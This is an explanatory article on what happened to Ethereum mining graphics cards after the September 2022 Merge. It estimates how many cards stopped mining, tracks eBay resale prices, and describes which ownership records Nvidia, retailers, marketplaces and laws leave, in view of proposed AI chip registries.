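# Used graphics cards after the Ethereum Merge and the records lost when they were resold

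## What was the Merge, and what did sellers know about who was mining?

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger of transactions shared by thousands of computers, with its own currency, ether. From 2015 until September 2022, it rewarded people for securing the ledger with heavy computation, which is called mining. Most Ethereum miners used graphics cards. A graphics card is a circuit board with a graphics processing unit (GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel), fast memory and a cooler, and manufacturers sell most of them for video games. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum changed how it secures the ledger, a switch its developers named the Merge, and mining income from Ethereum stopped that day.

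The Merge ended the main source of income from millions of graphics cards, perhaps 20 million by the rough count in Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022), and many owners sold theirs. Ownership records were already sparse before any of these cards were resold. Each card's first-sale record names its first buyer, who may have parted with it years ago. The missing ownership information has begun to matter because the cards can also run AI software, and because some proposals for governing AI involve a chip registry, an official list of chips with their owners and locations.

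### How mining paid, and why it stopped

Before the Merge, Ethereum used proof of work. A miner gathered pending transactions into a block, added an arbitrary number, and ran the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a long, unpredictable number called a hash. If the hash fell below a target set by the network's rules, the block counted and the miner collected the reward. If it didn't, the miner changed the arbitrary number and tried again. Nobody knows a better way to find a winning number than guessing, but checking one is almost instant.

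Miners measure their speed in guesses per second, called the hashrate. Tom's Hardware measured an RTX 3090, one of Nvidia's fastest gaming cards of the time, at about 120 million guesses a second (120 megahashes) on Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with nearly the same puzzle. The whole Ethereum network was then making around 900 trillion guesses a second (900 terahashes), so one card contributed about one guess in 7.5 million. With a new block every fifteen seconds or so, its owner would have waited three and a half years, on average, to win one. Most miners therefore joined pools, which combined many people's cards and shared out the winnings in small regular payments. To pay a miner, a pool needs a digital wallet to pay into and a tally of work done, but not a name or a card's serial number.

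According to CoinMarketCap, the miner who added a block received a fixed sum of new ether, the fees from its transactions, and an extra amount for including "uncles", which are valid blocks that narrowly lost the race to join the chain.

Ethereum's designers wanted to keep mining from moving to ASICs, chips built for a single task, as Bitcoin mining had. The design document *Dagger-Hashimoto* lists minimising the benefit of specialised hardware among its goals. Each guess required the machine to fetch scattered pieces of a data set that, according to Contract Cops' *Ethash*, ran to a few gigabytes and changed about every five days. Ethereum's documentation page *Mining algorithms* explains that this made reading memory, rather than arithmetic, the limit on speed. Gaming cards suited the task because they already had gigabytes of very fast memory. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-1057*,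 a proposal to change the mining algorithm, warned that ASICs had nonetheless become more efficient than GPUs and might supply as much as 40% of the network. Even so, Tom's Hardware described the network on the eve of the Merge as primarily GPU-driven. Shops' records matter here because anyone could mine with a card from an ordinary shop.

The Merge replaced proof of work with proof of stake. The people who add blocks, now called validators, qualify by locking up 32 ether (about $50,600 at the time) instead of by computing, and they risk losing some of it if they cheat. The work that graphics cards had been doing became unnecessary, and Ethereum's page *The Merge* puts the fall in the network's energy use at about 99.95%.

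Miners had fair warning of the switch. Each block added its difficulty to a running total, and the developers set proof of work to end when that total reached 58,750,000,000,000,000,000,000, rather than on a fixed date. Three weeks beforehand, the Ethereum Foundation's *Mainnet Merge Announcement* (2022) forecast that this would happen between 10 and 20 September.

The Merge immediately cut what a graphics card could earn. An RTX 3090 had grossed around $2.80 a day, almost all of it from Ethereum. When Tom's Hardware ran one on the day of the Merge, the best alternative that the mining program NiceHash found brought in about $0.65 a day, while the computer used $0.96 of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Mining a different coin directly on a carefully tuned card might still have cleared $0.70 a day, but that estimate was based on conditions before displaced miners moved to other coins.

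### From chip designer to first buyer

A new graphics card usually passes through several firms before reaching its user. Nvidia or its rival AMD designs the GPU. A board maker buys the chip, mounts it on a board with memory and a cooler, and sells the finished card to a distributor. The distributor supplies retailers, who sell to the public. A board maker may also supply a large customer directly, but Nvidia generally does not sell its GPUs to end users, according to *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (Fletcher and Sanchez, 2023), a US appeals court ruling in a suit by Nvidia's investors.

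Each firm keeps the records that it needs for billing, stock and warranty claims. Practice varies, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Who | What they normally record |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Model and quantity of chips, the board maker's account, the shipping address |
| Board maker | A serial number for each finished card, and the distributor or retailer that took the batch |
| Distributor | Quantity, the retailer's account, the delivery address, often serial numbers |
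| Retailer | The order and payment; a name and delivery address for online sales; sometimes the serial number |
| First buyer | A receipt, and perhaps a warranty registration |

Nobody on this list normally records what the buyer does with the card or who has it next, because they have little commercial reason to. A warranty department wants to know whether the serial number is genuine and when the card was sold, and a retailer mostly loses interest once the returns period ends.

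The records are also split among separate firms, with little to link them. The chip designer's invoice covers a bulk shipment of chips, which leaves before the finished cards have serial numbers. A shop that sells a card for cash may keep nothing that identifies the customer. To trace one card from Nvidia to a buyer's home, an investigator would need three or four companies to cooperate, and each would need to have recorded the serial number.

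### What Nvidia could track

The best evidence of how little the first seller knew comes from an earlier mining boom. In May 2022, four months before the Merge, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Nvidia over two quarters of its fiscal year 2018 (May to October 2017). Nvidia's gaming revenue grew 52% year on year in the first of those quarters and 25% in the second. In its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), the SEC found that mining was a significant factor in this growth and that Nvidia had failed to disclose it to investors. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

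According to the SEC's order, the company "could not track when and which specific Gaming GPUs" people bought for mining. It had reports from sales staff, particularly in China, who believed that miners were driving demand, and internal estimates that rested on "various assumptions". This evidence was enough to establish that mining mattered to revenue, which was all the SEC needed, but not to identify any individual card bought for mining.

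The finding may be less reliable because its wording comes from a settlement, and Nvidia had an interest in that wording. But the SEC had no obvious motive to understate what Nvidia could see, since its case was that Nvidia knew too much to stay silent. The finding also concerns what the cards were used for, which is a narrower matter than who owned them. Nvidia might in principle have known every buyer's name and still not known who was mining.

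According to the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026), from the trial court in the investors' suit, Nvidia had also launched a line of dedicated mining processors and marketed them to large mining operations. It knew the sales of these processors, and reported mining as a significant element of the revenue category that contained them. The figures in the order include about $150 million in the quarter to July 2017, $70 million in the next, and $289 million in the quarter to April 2018. Nvidia knew these sales because it sorted revenue by what a product was designed and marketed for, not because it had investigated these customers more closely than buyers of gaming cards. It counted the dedicated processors as mining sales and gaming cards as gaming sales, whoever bought them.

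Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in November 2017 that mining demand for gaming cards was "difficult to quantify". In August 2018 the chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that gamers could mine while they slept, so whether they had bought a card for gaming or mining was "kind of hard to say". He had a point, at least about small buyers, because they could use a card for both on the same day, and asking buyers at the till would not have settled which use it was for.

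The investors' complaint describes a much better-informed company. As Fletcher and Sanchez recount it, a former senior account manager in China claimed that Nvidia "kept meticulous track of who was buying its GPUs", including buyers further down the chain, and that regional managers fed the data into a central sales database. He recalled mining firms ordering 50,000 or 100,000 gaming cards at a time from Nvidia's partners. A former employee in Moscow remembered a retailer that sold 2,000 cards to one customer. Another former employee said miners came to Nvidia's headquarters about twice a month looking for cheap cards in bulk, and that Nvidia referred them to a distributor. The complaint adds that GeForce Experience, software that came with the cards, let Nvidia see in real time how people were using them.

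The appeals court had to take these allegations as true at that stage of the case. Judge Sanchez dissented, finding them insufficient even if true. A man who identified himself as another witness swore that he had never made several of the statements the complaint attributed to him, and the majority did not rely on him. A trial is unlikely to resolve these disputes. According to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G, the parties signed a $290 million settlement on 24 November 2026 and asked the court for preliminary approval. Borja (2026) reports in *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales* that Nvidia admits no wrongdoing in the settlement.

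Still, the two accounts conflict less than the litigation suggests. An order for 50,000 gaming cards stands out in a sales database because no gamer needs that many. But the database can't identify a miner who buys six from a shop, or track the 50,000 after they leave the first warehouse. Usage software could fill some of that gap, but only for cards whose users install it and leave it running, and miners don't need a program made for gamers. So Nvidia may well have had a decent idea of how many cards miners were using without being able to tell which ones.

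The investors' experts had to estimate mining sales from outside the company. Prysm Group, an economics consultancy, divided the rise in hashrate on the three most popular GPU-mined currencies by the speed of a GTX 1060, a cheap gaming card, and got about 16.9 million cards. It assigned 69% of them to Nvidia based on a market study, then multiplied by the card's list price less a third for the retailer's markup. This gave $1.728 billion of mining revenue over fifteen months, against the $602 million Nvidia had recorded for its mining processors. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, independently estimated a similar gap. I would trust the revenue estimate more than the card count, since using a slow card as the reference raises the count, but its low price brings the revenue back down. The calculation estimates total sales but doesn't identify who bought the cards.

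Nvidia later tried to influence miners' choices through the product itself. By 2021 it was selling the RTX 3060 with a limiter on Ethereum mining, according to Macgregor's *Nvidia won that billion-dollar crypto mining lawsuit*. A limiter makes a card less attractive to miners without identifying the buyer, so it adds nothing to the sales record.

### Existence, owner and location

"Tracking" a card can mean recording that it exists, who owns it, or where it is.

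If the retailer of the 2,000 cards in Moscow kept good books, the stock list would show that the cards existed, the invoice would name the customer, and a delivery note would give an address. These records would be accurate on the day of the sale in late 2017. The address would become wrong if the customer moved the cards to a cheaper building, and the name would become wrong if he sold them to a neighbour who left them on the same racks. The evidence that the cards exist would stay accurate longest, since it becomes wrong only when a card breaks for good or somebody scraps it.

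The three also come from different sources, and one does not establish the others. A company's accounts can prove that it owns a thousand cards without showing which country they are in. A customs form can place a crate of cards in a port on a certain day but name only the shipping agent. Hashrate is evidence only that cards exist. The 900 terahashes on the eve of the Merge meant that a very large number of machines were switched on, but did not show where they were or who had them. A day later, only the minority of cards that moved to other coins still produced that evidence. The rest still existed, but were no longer in the only public count that had ever included them.

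## How many cards stopped mining, and did they flood the market?

The investors' experts in the Nvidia case estimated the number of mining cards by dividing hashrate by the speed of one card, and the same method gives a rough count for the Merge. The network's hashrate is fairly well established, but the speed of the average card is mostly a guess. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) puts Ethereum's hashrate at 874 terahashes per second (TH/s) on 7 September 2022, about a week before the Merge, which is close to the 900 TH/s reported on the last day.

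### From hashrate to cards

An RTX 3080, a fast Nvidia gaming card from 2020, ran at about 95 megahashes per second (MH/s) on Ethereum. If miners had used only 3080s, reaching 900 TH/s would have taken about 9.5 million cards. Tom's Hardware thought a mix of slower and older cards was more likely, so it roughly estimated 20 million cards, or about 44 MH/s each.

The count is so uncertain because slow cards add much more to the number of cards than to the hashrate. Suppose half of the 874 TH/s came from cards running at 95 MH/s and half from old ones running at 30 MH/s. The fast half would take 4.6 million cards and the slow half 14.6 million. Three quarters of the cards would then be old, and a modest error in their share of the hashrate would change the total by millions.

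The hardware's dollar value doesn't help much in counting the cards either, because used cards sold for similar amounts per unit of mining speed. In August 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), an RTX 3080 averaged $665 on eBay and an RTX 3070, which mines at about 60 MH/s, averaged $463. That is $7.00 per MH/s for the 3080 and $7.70 for the 3070. Luxor, which ran an Ethereum mining pool, valued the network's machines at about $8 billion, but that could describe a smaller number of fast cards or a larger number of slow ones. Valuations also differed. In The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022), Mark D'Aria, who runs the used-card dealer Bitpro, put the figure at $10 billion to $20 billion.

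Some of the hashrate came from ASICs. If they supplied the 40% mentioned earlier, graphics cards supplied 524 TH/s, or about 12 million cards at 44 MH/s each. But 40% is probably too high, since it came from people arguing for a change of algorithm to shut ASICs out. Kiffer and colleagues say ASICs were not prominent on Ethereum, and DSHR's Blog mentions only "a few", naming a model that the manufacturer Bitmain launched two months before the Merge. Some were certainly in use, because BIT Mining, a listed company, told The Block that it mined ether with ASICs instead of GPUs. If ASICs supplied a tenth of the hashrate, the estimate of 20 million cards would fall to 18 million.

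### Where the hashrate went

A miner whose income stopped on 15 September could switch the same card to mining another coin within minutes. To measure how many did, Kiffer and colleagues at ETH Zurich examined the 100 most valuable proof-of-work coins and selected those whose hashrate visibly jumped around the Merge. They added EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair, two new copies of Ethereum that still used mining.

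These coins use different puzzles, and a card makes more guesses per second on some than on others, so their hashrates can't simply be added together. The researchers looked up the speed of twelve popular mining cards on each puzzle and divided it by the same card's speed on Ethereum's. The typical card ran 1.94 times as fast on the puzzle used by a coin called Ergo as on Ethereum's, and 0.48 times as fast on Ravencoin's. Dividing a coin's hashrate by its ratio gives the equivalent Ethereum hashrate.

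Ergo's hashrate, for example, rose from 26 TH/s on 7 September to 149 TH/s on the day of the Merge. Dividing the increase of 123 TH/s by 1.94 gives about 64 TH/s of former Ethereum capacity. The researchers also calculated a cautious figure of 50 TH/s by dividing by 2.45, the highest ratio among the twelve cards, which assumes that only the cards best suited to Ergo moved there.

The cautious estimate of hashrate gained by the twenty most affected coins peaked on 15 September at 358 TH/s, or 41% of what Ethereum had lost (48% with the typical ratios). Ethereum Classic took well over half of the gain, and five coins together took 98%. The researchers followed those five block by block until 1 March 2023. Their gain levelled off within days of the peak and then declined slowly. On the last day it still equalled at least 12% of Ethereum's old hashrate (14% with the typical ratios).

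Mining other coins paid poorly. The researchers measured profitability by dividing the dollar value of each coin's rewards and fees by the computation spent earning them. Five months after the Merge, it had settled 87.7% below Ethereum's old level. This isn't surprising because, according to The Block, the leading alternatives paid miners just over $1 million a day before the Merge, compared with around $20 million from Ethereum. In discussion forums, Kiffer and colleagues found miners who carried on because they were betting on a coin's future price, because they wanted the heat, or out of conviction.

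A week before the Merge, Luxor's *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022) estimated that other coins could take an extra 139 TH/s, or 15.9% of Ethereum's total, before the average miner stopped covering the cost of electricity. That left 734 TH/s they could not absorb. The estimate assumed power at six cents a kilowatt-hour and hardware of average efficiency. Luxor's chief operating officer gave The Block a figure of about 100 TH/s. The hashrate still on those coins in March, between 105 and 122 TH/s, falls between the two forecasts.

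The forecasts estimated break-even points, but on the first day more than twice the profitable amount of hashrate kept mining, and many owners then mined at a loss for weeks. One month after the Merge, DSHR's Blog quoted a tally showing that 23.3% of Ethereum's former mining capacity was still running, down from 24.9% a week earlier. That drop was equivalent to 232,000 RTX 3070s, or about 33,000 a day. By then no coin earned enough to cover electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The tally and the ETH Zurich study used different methods, so combining their figures gives only rough estimates, but somewhat over half of the capacity seems to have stopped at once, another fifth or so within a month, and a further tenth by March.

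The 12% is a minimum for computing power, but not necessarily for graphics cards. An ASIC built for Ethereum can switch only to a closely related coin such as Ethereum Classic, a move that BIT Mining raised as a possibility. It also uses less electricity per guess, so it can stay profitable when a graphics card can't. If ASICs made up much of what was still running in March, more cards had stopped than one would infer from the 12%.

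The researchers could also follow mining pools from coin to coin because many of the addresses that collect rewards are labeled with a pool's name. They found that most pools kept operating, but they could not follow the individual miners in those pools.

### How many cards could have been for sale?

If 12% of 874 TH/s stayed, about 105 TH/s was still running in March 2023 and 769 TH/s had gone. That is 8.1 million cards if they were all RTX 3080s, or 17.5 million at 44 MH/s each.

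Whichever average speed is assumed, these figures are an upper limit on resale after the Merge, because a card that stops mining isn't necessarily sold. One miner told The Block that he would pause his machines if mining Ethereum Classic wasn't profitable, but "won't dump them". Another planned to sell later, preferably during the next boom in mining hardware. Two large firms, Hut 8 and HIVE, were switching their cards to AI and other heavy computing. Other cards stayed in the same computers and were used for gaming again, and some were scrap.

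The ceiling also excludes miners who quit before the Merge. Kiffer and colleagues note that Ethereum's hashrate before the Merge was 18.6% below its all-time high from a few months earlier. That implies a high of around 1,070 TH/s and a loss of about 200 TH/s over the summer. At 44 MH/s per card, the loss equals another 4.5 million cards, or 2.1 million if they were RTX 3080s. Some may only have been switched off until ether's price recovered, but *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* (Harper, 2022) reported that many miners Luxor knew of had sold their machines that summer to get ahead of the rush.

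### Counting from sales instead

Another way to estimate the number of mining cards is from the share of new cards that miners had bought. Published figures include 10%, 25%, 30% and 35%, but they measure different things.

The 10% figure comes from Bitpro's estimate that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in about eighteen months. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided this by $1,056, the average price of a desktop card in 2021, and got 14.2 million cards between October 2020 and March 2022. Manufacturers shipped about 73.55 million desktop cards in that period, so miners bought 19% of them. The article then halved that share to about 10% because roughly as many GPUs go into laptops as into desktops. Some people mined on gaming laptops, but mining farms used desktop cards, so 19% is the more useful figure here. The share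 would be lower if miners paid more than the average buyer. At $1,358, the average price of a high-end card in early 2021, $15 billion would buy 11 million cards, or 15% of those shipped.

The 25% figure comes from Jon Peddie Research, which tracks graphics card shipments, and covers only the first quarter of 2021. As Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) explains, the firm compares the number of cards sold with the number of PCs sold. When the ratio rises above its usual trend, the firm attributes the extra cards to miners. People upgrading old computers to play games at home during the pandemic would also raise the ratio, and the firm admitted that parts shortages had made the model less precise. According to PC Gamer's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021*, the figure covers only professional operations, which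 would make it too low.

The firm put the miners' purchases at 700,000 cards, so its 25% share also implies a total of only 2.8 million. Yet Jon Peddie Research (2021) counted 37 million cards shipped in the first three quarters of that year, or more than 12 million a quarter, and 700,000 is about 6% of that quarterly figure. The 25% makes sense only as a share of some narrower group, perhaps the mid-range and high-end gaming cards that miners wanted.

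The highest estimate is 35% of the consumer cards bought in the run-up to the late-2021 peak in cryptocurrency prices. Thubron's *Used graphics card prices fall up to 50%* attributes this figure to Bloomberg and gives no method. TechCentral cites the same share as "one estimate" of how much of the consumer market could vanish, but also reports a far smaller estimate from Pierre Ferragu, an analyst at New Street Research, who thought miners had bought $3 billion worth of cards since the start of 2021. At average prices, that is fewer than 3 million cards. Even if all of them were RTX 3080s, they could have supplied less than a third of Ethereum's hashrate.

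Harper calculated Luxor's 30% by dividing the value of all the GPUs mining ether, which Luxor then put at $7.19 billion, by one year's worldwide GPU sales, $23.9 billion. Miners had accumulated those GPUs over several years, so the ratio doesn't measure the fraction of new cards that went to miners. The sales figure is also doubtful. GfxSpeak's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021* reports more than twice as much for graphics cards alone, which would lower Luxor's 30% to 14%.

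Of these estimates, the 14.2 million cards behind the 10% figure fit the hashrate best. To supply all of Ethereum's hashrate, they would have needed to average about 62 MH/s, roughly the speed of an RTX 3070, or less if older cards were also still running. That favours a total in the teens of millions over 9.5 million. But the agreement may be partly circular. D'Aria calculated the value of miners' cards from the hashrate, and if Bitpro estimated their spending the same way, the sales figure also comes from the hashrate.

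### Did a flood reach eBay?

Nearly everyone expected a flood of used cards. In *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, Tom's Hardware thought it very likely that a large share of the 20 million cards would go on sale within a month or two. D'Aria expected prices to fall by 5% to 10% a week "for quite a while". Harper forecast a milder drop of 25% by the end of the year, with 15% as the best case and 50% as the worst.

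A flood of used cards should lower prices and raise sales from around mid-September. Tom's Hardware recorded eBay prices and sales throughout the period. The last column of this table adds up sales of all the models it tracked from the two generations on sale before the Merge, excluding cards launched afterwards.

| Period | Average RTX 3080 price | RTX 3080s sold | All tracked cards sold |
|---|---|---|---|
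| 28 April–12 May 2021 | $2,235 | 1,177 | n/a |
| 9–23 September 2021 | $1,672 | 888 | n/a |
| January 2022 | $1,613 | 1,569 | 18,465 |
| April 2022 | $1,114 | 1,419 | 16,561 |
| May 2022 | $899 | 1,197 | 13,443 |
| June 2022 | $728 | 1,134 | 12,313 |
| July 2022 | $696 | 1,186 | 13,163 |
| August 2022 | $665 | 1,066 | 12,169 |
| September 2022 | $585 | 1,520 | 15,323 |
| October 2022 | $562 | 2,038 | 18,488 |
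| November 2022 | $594 | 2,137 | 19,178 |
| December 2022 | $616 | 2,000 | 18,998 |
| January 2023 | $588 | 1,522 | 16,697 |
| May 2023 | $458 | 1,028 | 11,658 |

Most of the price fall came too early for the Merge to have caused it directly. The RTX 3080's price fell by $1,051 between January and October 2022, with $948 of that drop coming by August. Other models' prices fell in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022) gives the average fall in its title. A separate collection of eBay prices, Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), also shows a long decline, with a small rise just before the Merge that its author couldn't explain.

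The crash in cryptocurrency prices explains much of the fall in card prices. Tom's Hardware estimated in May 2021 that an RTX 3090 earned more than $28 a day from mining. Just before the Merge, it earned $2.80, so 90% of the income that had justified high card prices was already gone. Card prices had followed mining income before. According to Harper, when China banned mining in 2021, income per unit of hashrate fell 47% from May to June, and the price of the RTX 3080 fell 11% in June and another 16% in July.

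Sales volumes in the first half of 2022 don't suggest a flood either. Tom's Hardware reported the "beginning of the mining exodus" in April, and in May it reported that many miners appeared to be clearing out their stock. But the number of cards sold on eBay dropped by a third between January and June, while prices more than halved. If a surge of sellers had been the main cause of the fall in prices, sales should have risen. It is more likely that buyers left, and miners had been among the keenest buyers.

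New cards were also piling up. Tom's Hardware pointed out in May 2022 that Nvidia and AMD plan production six to twelve months ahead, so they were still filling orders based on demand during the boom. By September the RTX 3090 Ti, which had launched that year at $1,999, cost $1,099 new, and anyone selling a used card had to undercut prices like that.

More cards sold each day after the Merge. In the first fourteen days of September, eBay sellers sold 5,279 of the tracked cards, or 377 a day. Subtracting those from the month's total leaves 10,044 for the remaining sixteen days, or 628 a day. Sales of the RTX 3080 alone rose from 29 a day to 70. The two counts may have filtered out junk listings differently. Nvidia also unveiled its next generation of cards, the RTX 40 series, a few days after the Merge, which gave gamers a reason to sell too. Tom's Hardware thought much of September's price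 fall came after that announcement. Still, gamers alone probably don't account for a two-thirds rise in daily sales that began around the date of the Merge.

Comparing two older cards helps to separate the effect of the end of mining from that of a new generation of cards. AMD's RX 5700 XT was a favourite with miners, and Nvidia's RTX 2060 was less so. The new generation should have lowered the prices of both. From August to December, the RX 5700 XT fell 39%, from $276 to $168, while the RTX 2060 fell 15%, from $217 to $184. The AMD card ended up cheaper even though it was about 30% faster in Tom's Hardware's gaming tests. Part of the gap may reflect the Nvidia card's extra features, but those hadn't changed since August, whereas mining had ended. Monthly sales of the RX 5700 XT barely moved until December, so lost demand from miners probably mattered more here than a rush of sellers.

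Even so, sales in November 2022, the busiest month after the Merge, were only 4% higher than in January, eight months before it. Prices didn't collapse either. By December the RTX 3080 was 7% below its August average and the RTX 3060 Ti was 22% below. Both prices fell less than Harper had predicted in the middle forecast. The RTX 3080's price rose in November and December, and Tom's Hardware suggested that the surplus of new cards might have run out.

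SiliconANGLE's *Sales of computer graphics cards slump to lowest level in two decades* (2022) reports that sales of new desktop cards in the third quarter of 2022 were the lowest since 2005. Cheap used cards may have taken some sales, but miners had also stopped buying, the economy was slowing, and many people had bought a computer during the pandemic and didn't need another. The slump is therefore a poor measure of how many used cards were available.

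eBay buyers bought about 72,000 of the tracked cards from September to December 2022. Even if miners had sold all of them, which is certainly not the case, that would be less than 1% of the 8.1 million cards in the lower estimate and about 0.4% of the 17.5 million in the higher one. Miners stored the rest, used them for other work, or sold them elsewhere, for instance through local classified ads, livestream auctions, or dealers like Bitpro that buy in bulk. eBay's totals don't show how many cards were stored, reused, or sold elsewhere.

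eBay's prices also give some evidence about nearby markets. A buyer who can get an RTX 3080 for $400 from a dealer in the next town won't pay $600 for one online, so a huge supply of cheap cards that eBay's customers could easily buy should have lowered eBay's prices too. A glut in a country where people rarely use eBay might not have affected them. There was no delayed flood on eBay in the spring either. By May 2023 the RTX 3080 had fallen to $458, but sales of the tracked cards were lower than in August 2022, when the cards could still be used to mine Ethereum.

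## What records does the resale of a card leave?

People bought about 72,000 cards on eBay, which identifies its sellers and keeps accounts, in the last four months of 2022. Many other ex-mining cards were sold with fewer records. A classified-ads site may have a record only of the advertisement, and a buyer and seller who meet in person and use cash needn't write anything down.

This table lists the records a resale usually leaves in each of six channels. Dealers and small sites vary widely, so their rows describe only common practice.

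| Channel | Seller's identity | Buyer's identity and address | Model and serial number | Who can obtain the record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Legal name, birth date, tax number | Name and delivery address | Model; serial number only if the seller adds it | Buyer and seller; police and agencies on request | Public listing about 90 days; company records in Europe generally 6–10 years |
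| Local classified site | Username, email or phone number | Often nothing | Model; rarely a serial number | Police, through the site | Varies; may end when the user deletes the account |
| Cash sale in person | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody, unless the two kept messages | As long as they keep the messages |
| Bulk lot sold to a dealer | Name and payment details on the invoice | The dealer; its own customers appear in separate records | Model and quantity; serial numbers if the dealer logs them | The dealer, tax inspectors, courts | Usually several years for invoices |
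| Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace | Verified name, address and contact details | Payment and delivery records | Model; serial number optional | The platform and Chinese authorities | At least 3 years after the sale |
| Livestream auction on a Chinese platform | As for Xianyu, plus the streaming account | Payment and delivery records, if the bidder paid through the platform | Video of the cards; serial number only if legible | The platform and Chinese authorities | At least 3 years |

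A card can be sold through any channel without its serial number, since buyers choose an RTX 3080 by its price and condition. Some sellers photograph the serial number anyway, to protect themselves against a buyer who returns a different, broken card. The number then appears only in a picture, so an ordinary text search won't find it.

### Selling one card at a time

Of the channels for selling single cards, eBay probably leaves the fullest record. Under eBay's *User Privacy Notice* (2025), sellers must give a legal name, a date of birth, and a tax or social security number. After a sale, eBay gives the buyer and seller each other's names and shipping details, so the seller has a second copy of the buyer's address, which the buyer can ask the seller to erase. The 2022 terms may have differed in detail.

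An eBay listing stays visible for about 90 days after it closes, according to *Law enforcement*, eBay's page for Australian police and agencies. The listing for a card sold on the day of the Merge was therefore no longer publicly visible by mid-December 2022. Sellers can look up older prices and volumes in an eBay research tool, but it covers only the last three years, which no longer include 2022.

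eBay keeps records for longer. ConductAtlas' *European Retention Periods Six to Ten Years* (2026), an entry on a site that monitors companies' terms, quotes eBay as saying that it generally keeps data in Europe for six to ten years. On that basis, European records of sales from late 2022 should last until at least late 2028. Police and government agencies can request them through a dedicated system.

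eBay could ask for serial numbers if it wanted to, because it already demands an identifier for one kind of used part. In a reply to the US road-safety regulator, eBay (2026) explained that anyone listing a used airbag must give the identification number of the vehicle it came from. The reply also reveals a weakness in such a rule. Sellers ship airbags straight to buyers, so eBay never handles one and depends on what the sellers type. A seller of graphics cards could invent a serial number just as easily.

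The regulator also asked for every listing from the past ten years that eBay knew involved a substandard or counterfeit airbag. eBay answered that it doesn't keep records that would allow a complete answer, but it searched the listings of the seller accounts the regulator had named. An investigator who can name a miner's account probably has a much better chance of getting sales records than one who knows only that some RTX 3080s are missing.

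Buyers and sellers on local classified sites and forums usually arrange payment themselves. Szewczyk's *Miners are dumping GPUs via livestreamed auctions* mentions a seller on a local technology forum in Australia who sold 19 RX 6700 XTs, a mid-range AMD card, for A$440 each, or A$8,360 in total. For sales like these, a forum would typically have the seller's username, email address and advert, and perhaps private messages in which buyers gave their addresses. If the buyers collected their cards and paid in cash, the forum might have no record of who the buyers were.

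### Selling in bulk

A miner with hundreds of cards may not want to deal with hundreds of buyers. A bulk dealer will buy the whole lot at a lower price, then test the cards and resell them. For its accounts, the dealer needs an invoice with the seller's name, a price, and usually a model and quantity. The invoice doesn't need serial numbers, but a careful dealer may log them during testing so it can check that a returned card is one it sold.

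Many places also license second-hand dealers to curb the sale of stolen goods, and some require them to record the seller's identity and the item's serial number. A dealer's records may therefore be far better or far worse than eBay's. Tax rules usually require a business to keep its invoices for several years, but a dealer may delete its test logs as soon as the last warranty ends.

The livestream auctions of June 2022, in which sellers showed cards on live video and viewers bid for them, attracted a lot of press attention. According to Liu's *Crypto Miners Start Dumping GPUs, RTX 3080s Listed for $523*, miners in China were selling the RTX 3060 Ti this way for $300 to $350, while sellers flooded Xianyu with other cards of the same generation. Some listings offered an RTX 3080 for 3,500 yuan ($523), but some of the advertised prices were bait from sellers who wanted $600 to $750.

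The reports don't establish how many cards sold at these auctions. TechRadar's *Cryptominers are selling off loads of cheap GPUs via livestreams* and Szewczyk both drew on the Tom's Hardware report, and all three articles are based on a handful of social media posts. One post that TechRadar quotes, from 21 June, attributes the auctions to Chinese miners and "South Asian ecafes", so some of the cards may have been outside China. Liu suspected that scalpers were also selling on Xianyu, and their cards may never have been used for mining.

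A livestreamed auction leaves a video from which a viewer could identify the card model and estimate how many cards were on the table. An investigator would still need the payment and delivery records to connect a card with its buyer. If bidders paid the auctioneer privately, the platform may have the video but no record of where the cards went.

### What the law makes platforms record

Rules in the United States, the European Union and China require online platforms to collect information about sellers. These rules are meant to catch counterfeiters, collect tax and protect consumers, not to trace goods.

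The US INFORM Consumers Act is meant to deter anonymous sales of counterfeit and stolen goods, as Settlemyer and Woo explain in *The INFORM Consumers Act as a Brand Protection Tool*. It requires online marketplaces to collect and verify each "high-volume" seller's name, bank details, tax number and contact details. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Collection, Verification, and Disclosure of Information by Online Marketplaces to Inform Consumers*, defines a high-volume seller as one with at least 200 sales of "new or unused" consumer products, and at least $5,000 in revenue, within twelve months. PolicyRisk's summary omits "new or unused", but guidance from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, includes it.

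A miner could thus sell a thousand used cards on eBay, and none would count towards the 200. A shop that reached the threshold by selling new goods would come under the Act, whatever else it sold. In any case, the Act took effect only on 27 June 2023, nine months after the Merge.

The other US rule concerns tax. Marketplaces and payment firms use Form 1099-K to report what they paid a seller during the year, but they must file it only if the payments exceed $20,000 and the transactions exceed 200, according to the *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025) from the IRS, the US tax agency. Congress lowered the threshold in 2021, but Bramwell's *IRS Issues New FAQs on $20,000 Form 1099-K Threshold Under OBBBA* (2025) reports that Congress has since restored the old one, starting with the 2022 tax year. A seller of graphics cards reaches the dollar limit long before the transaction limit. At October 2022's average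 eBay price of $562, a seller passed $20,000 with the 36th RTX 3080, but no form was required until the 201st sale.

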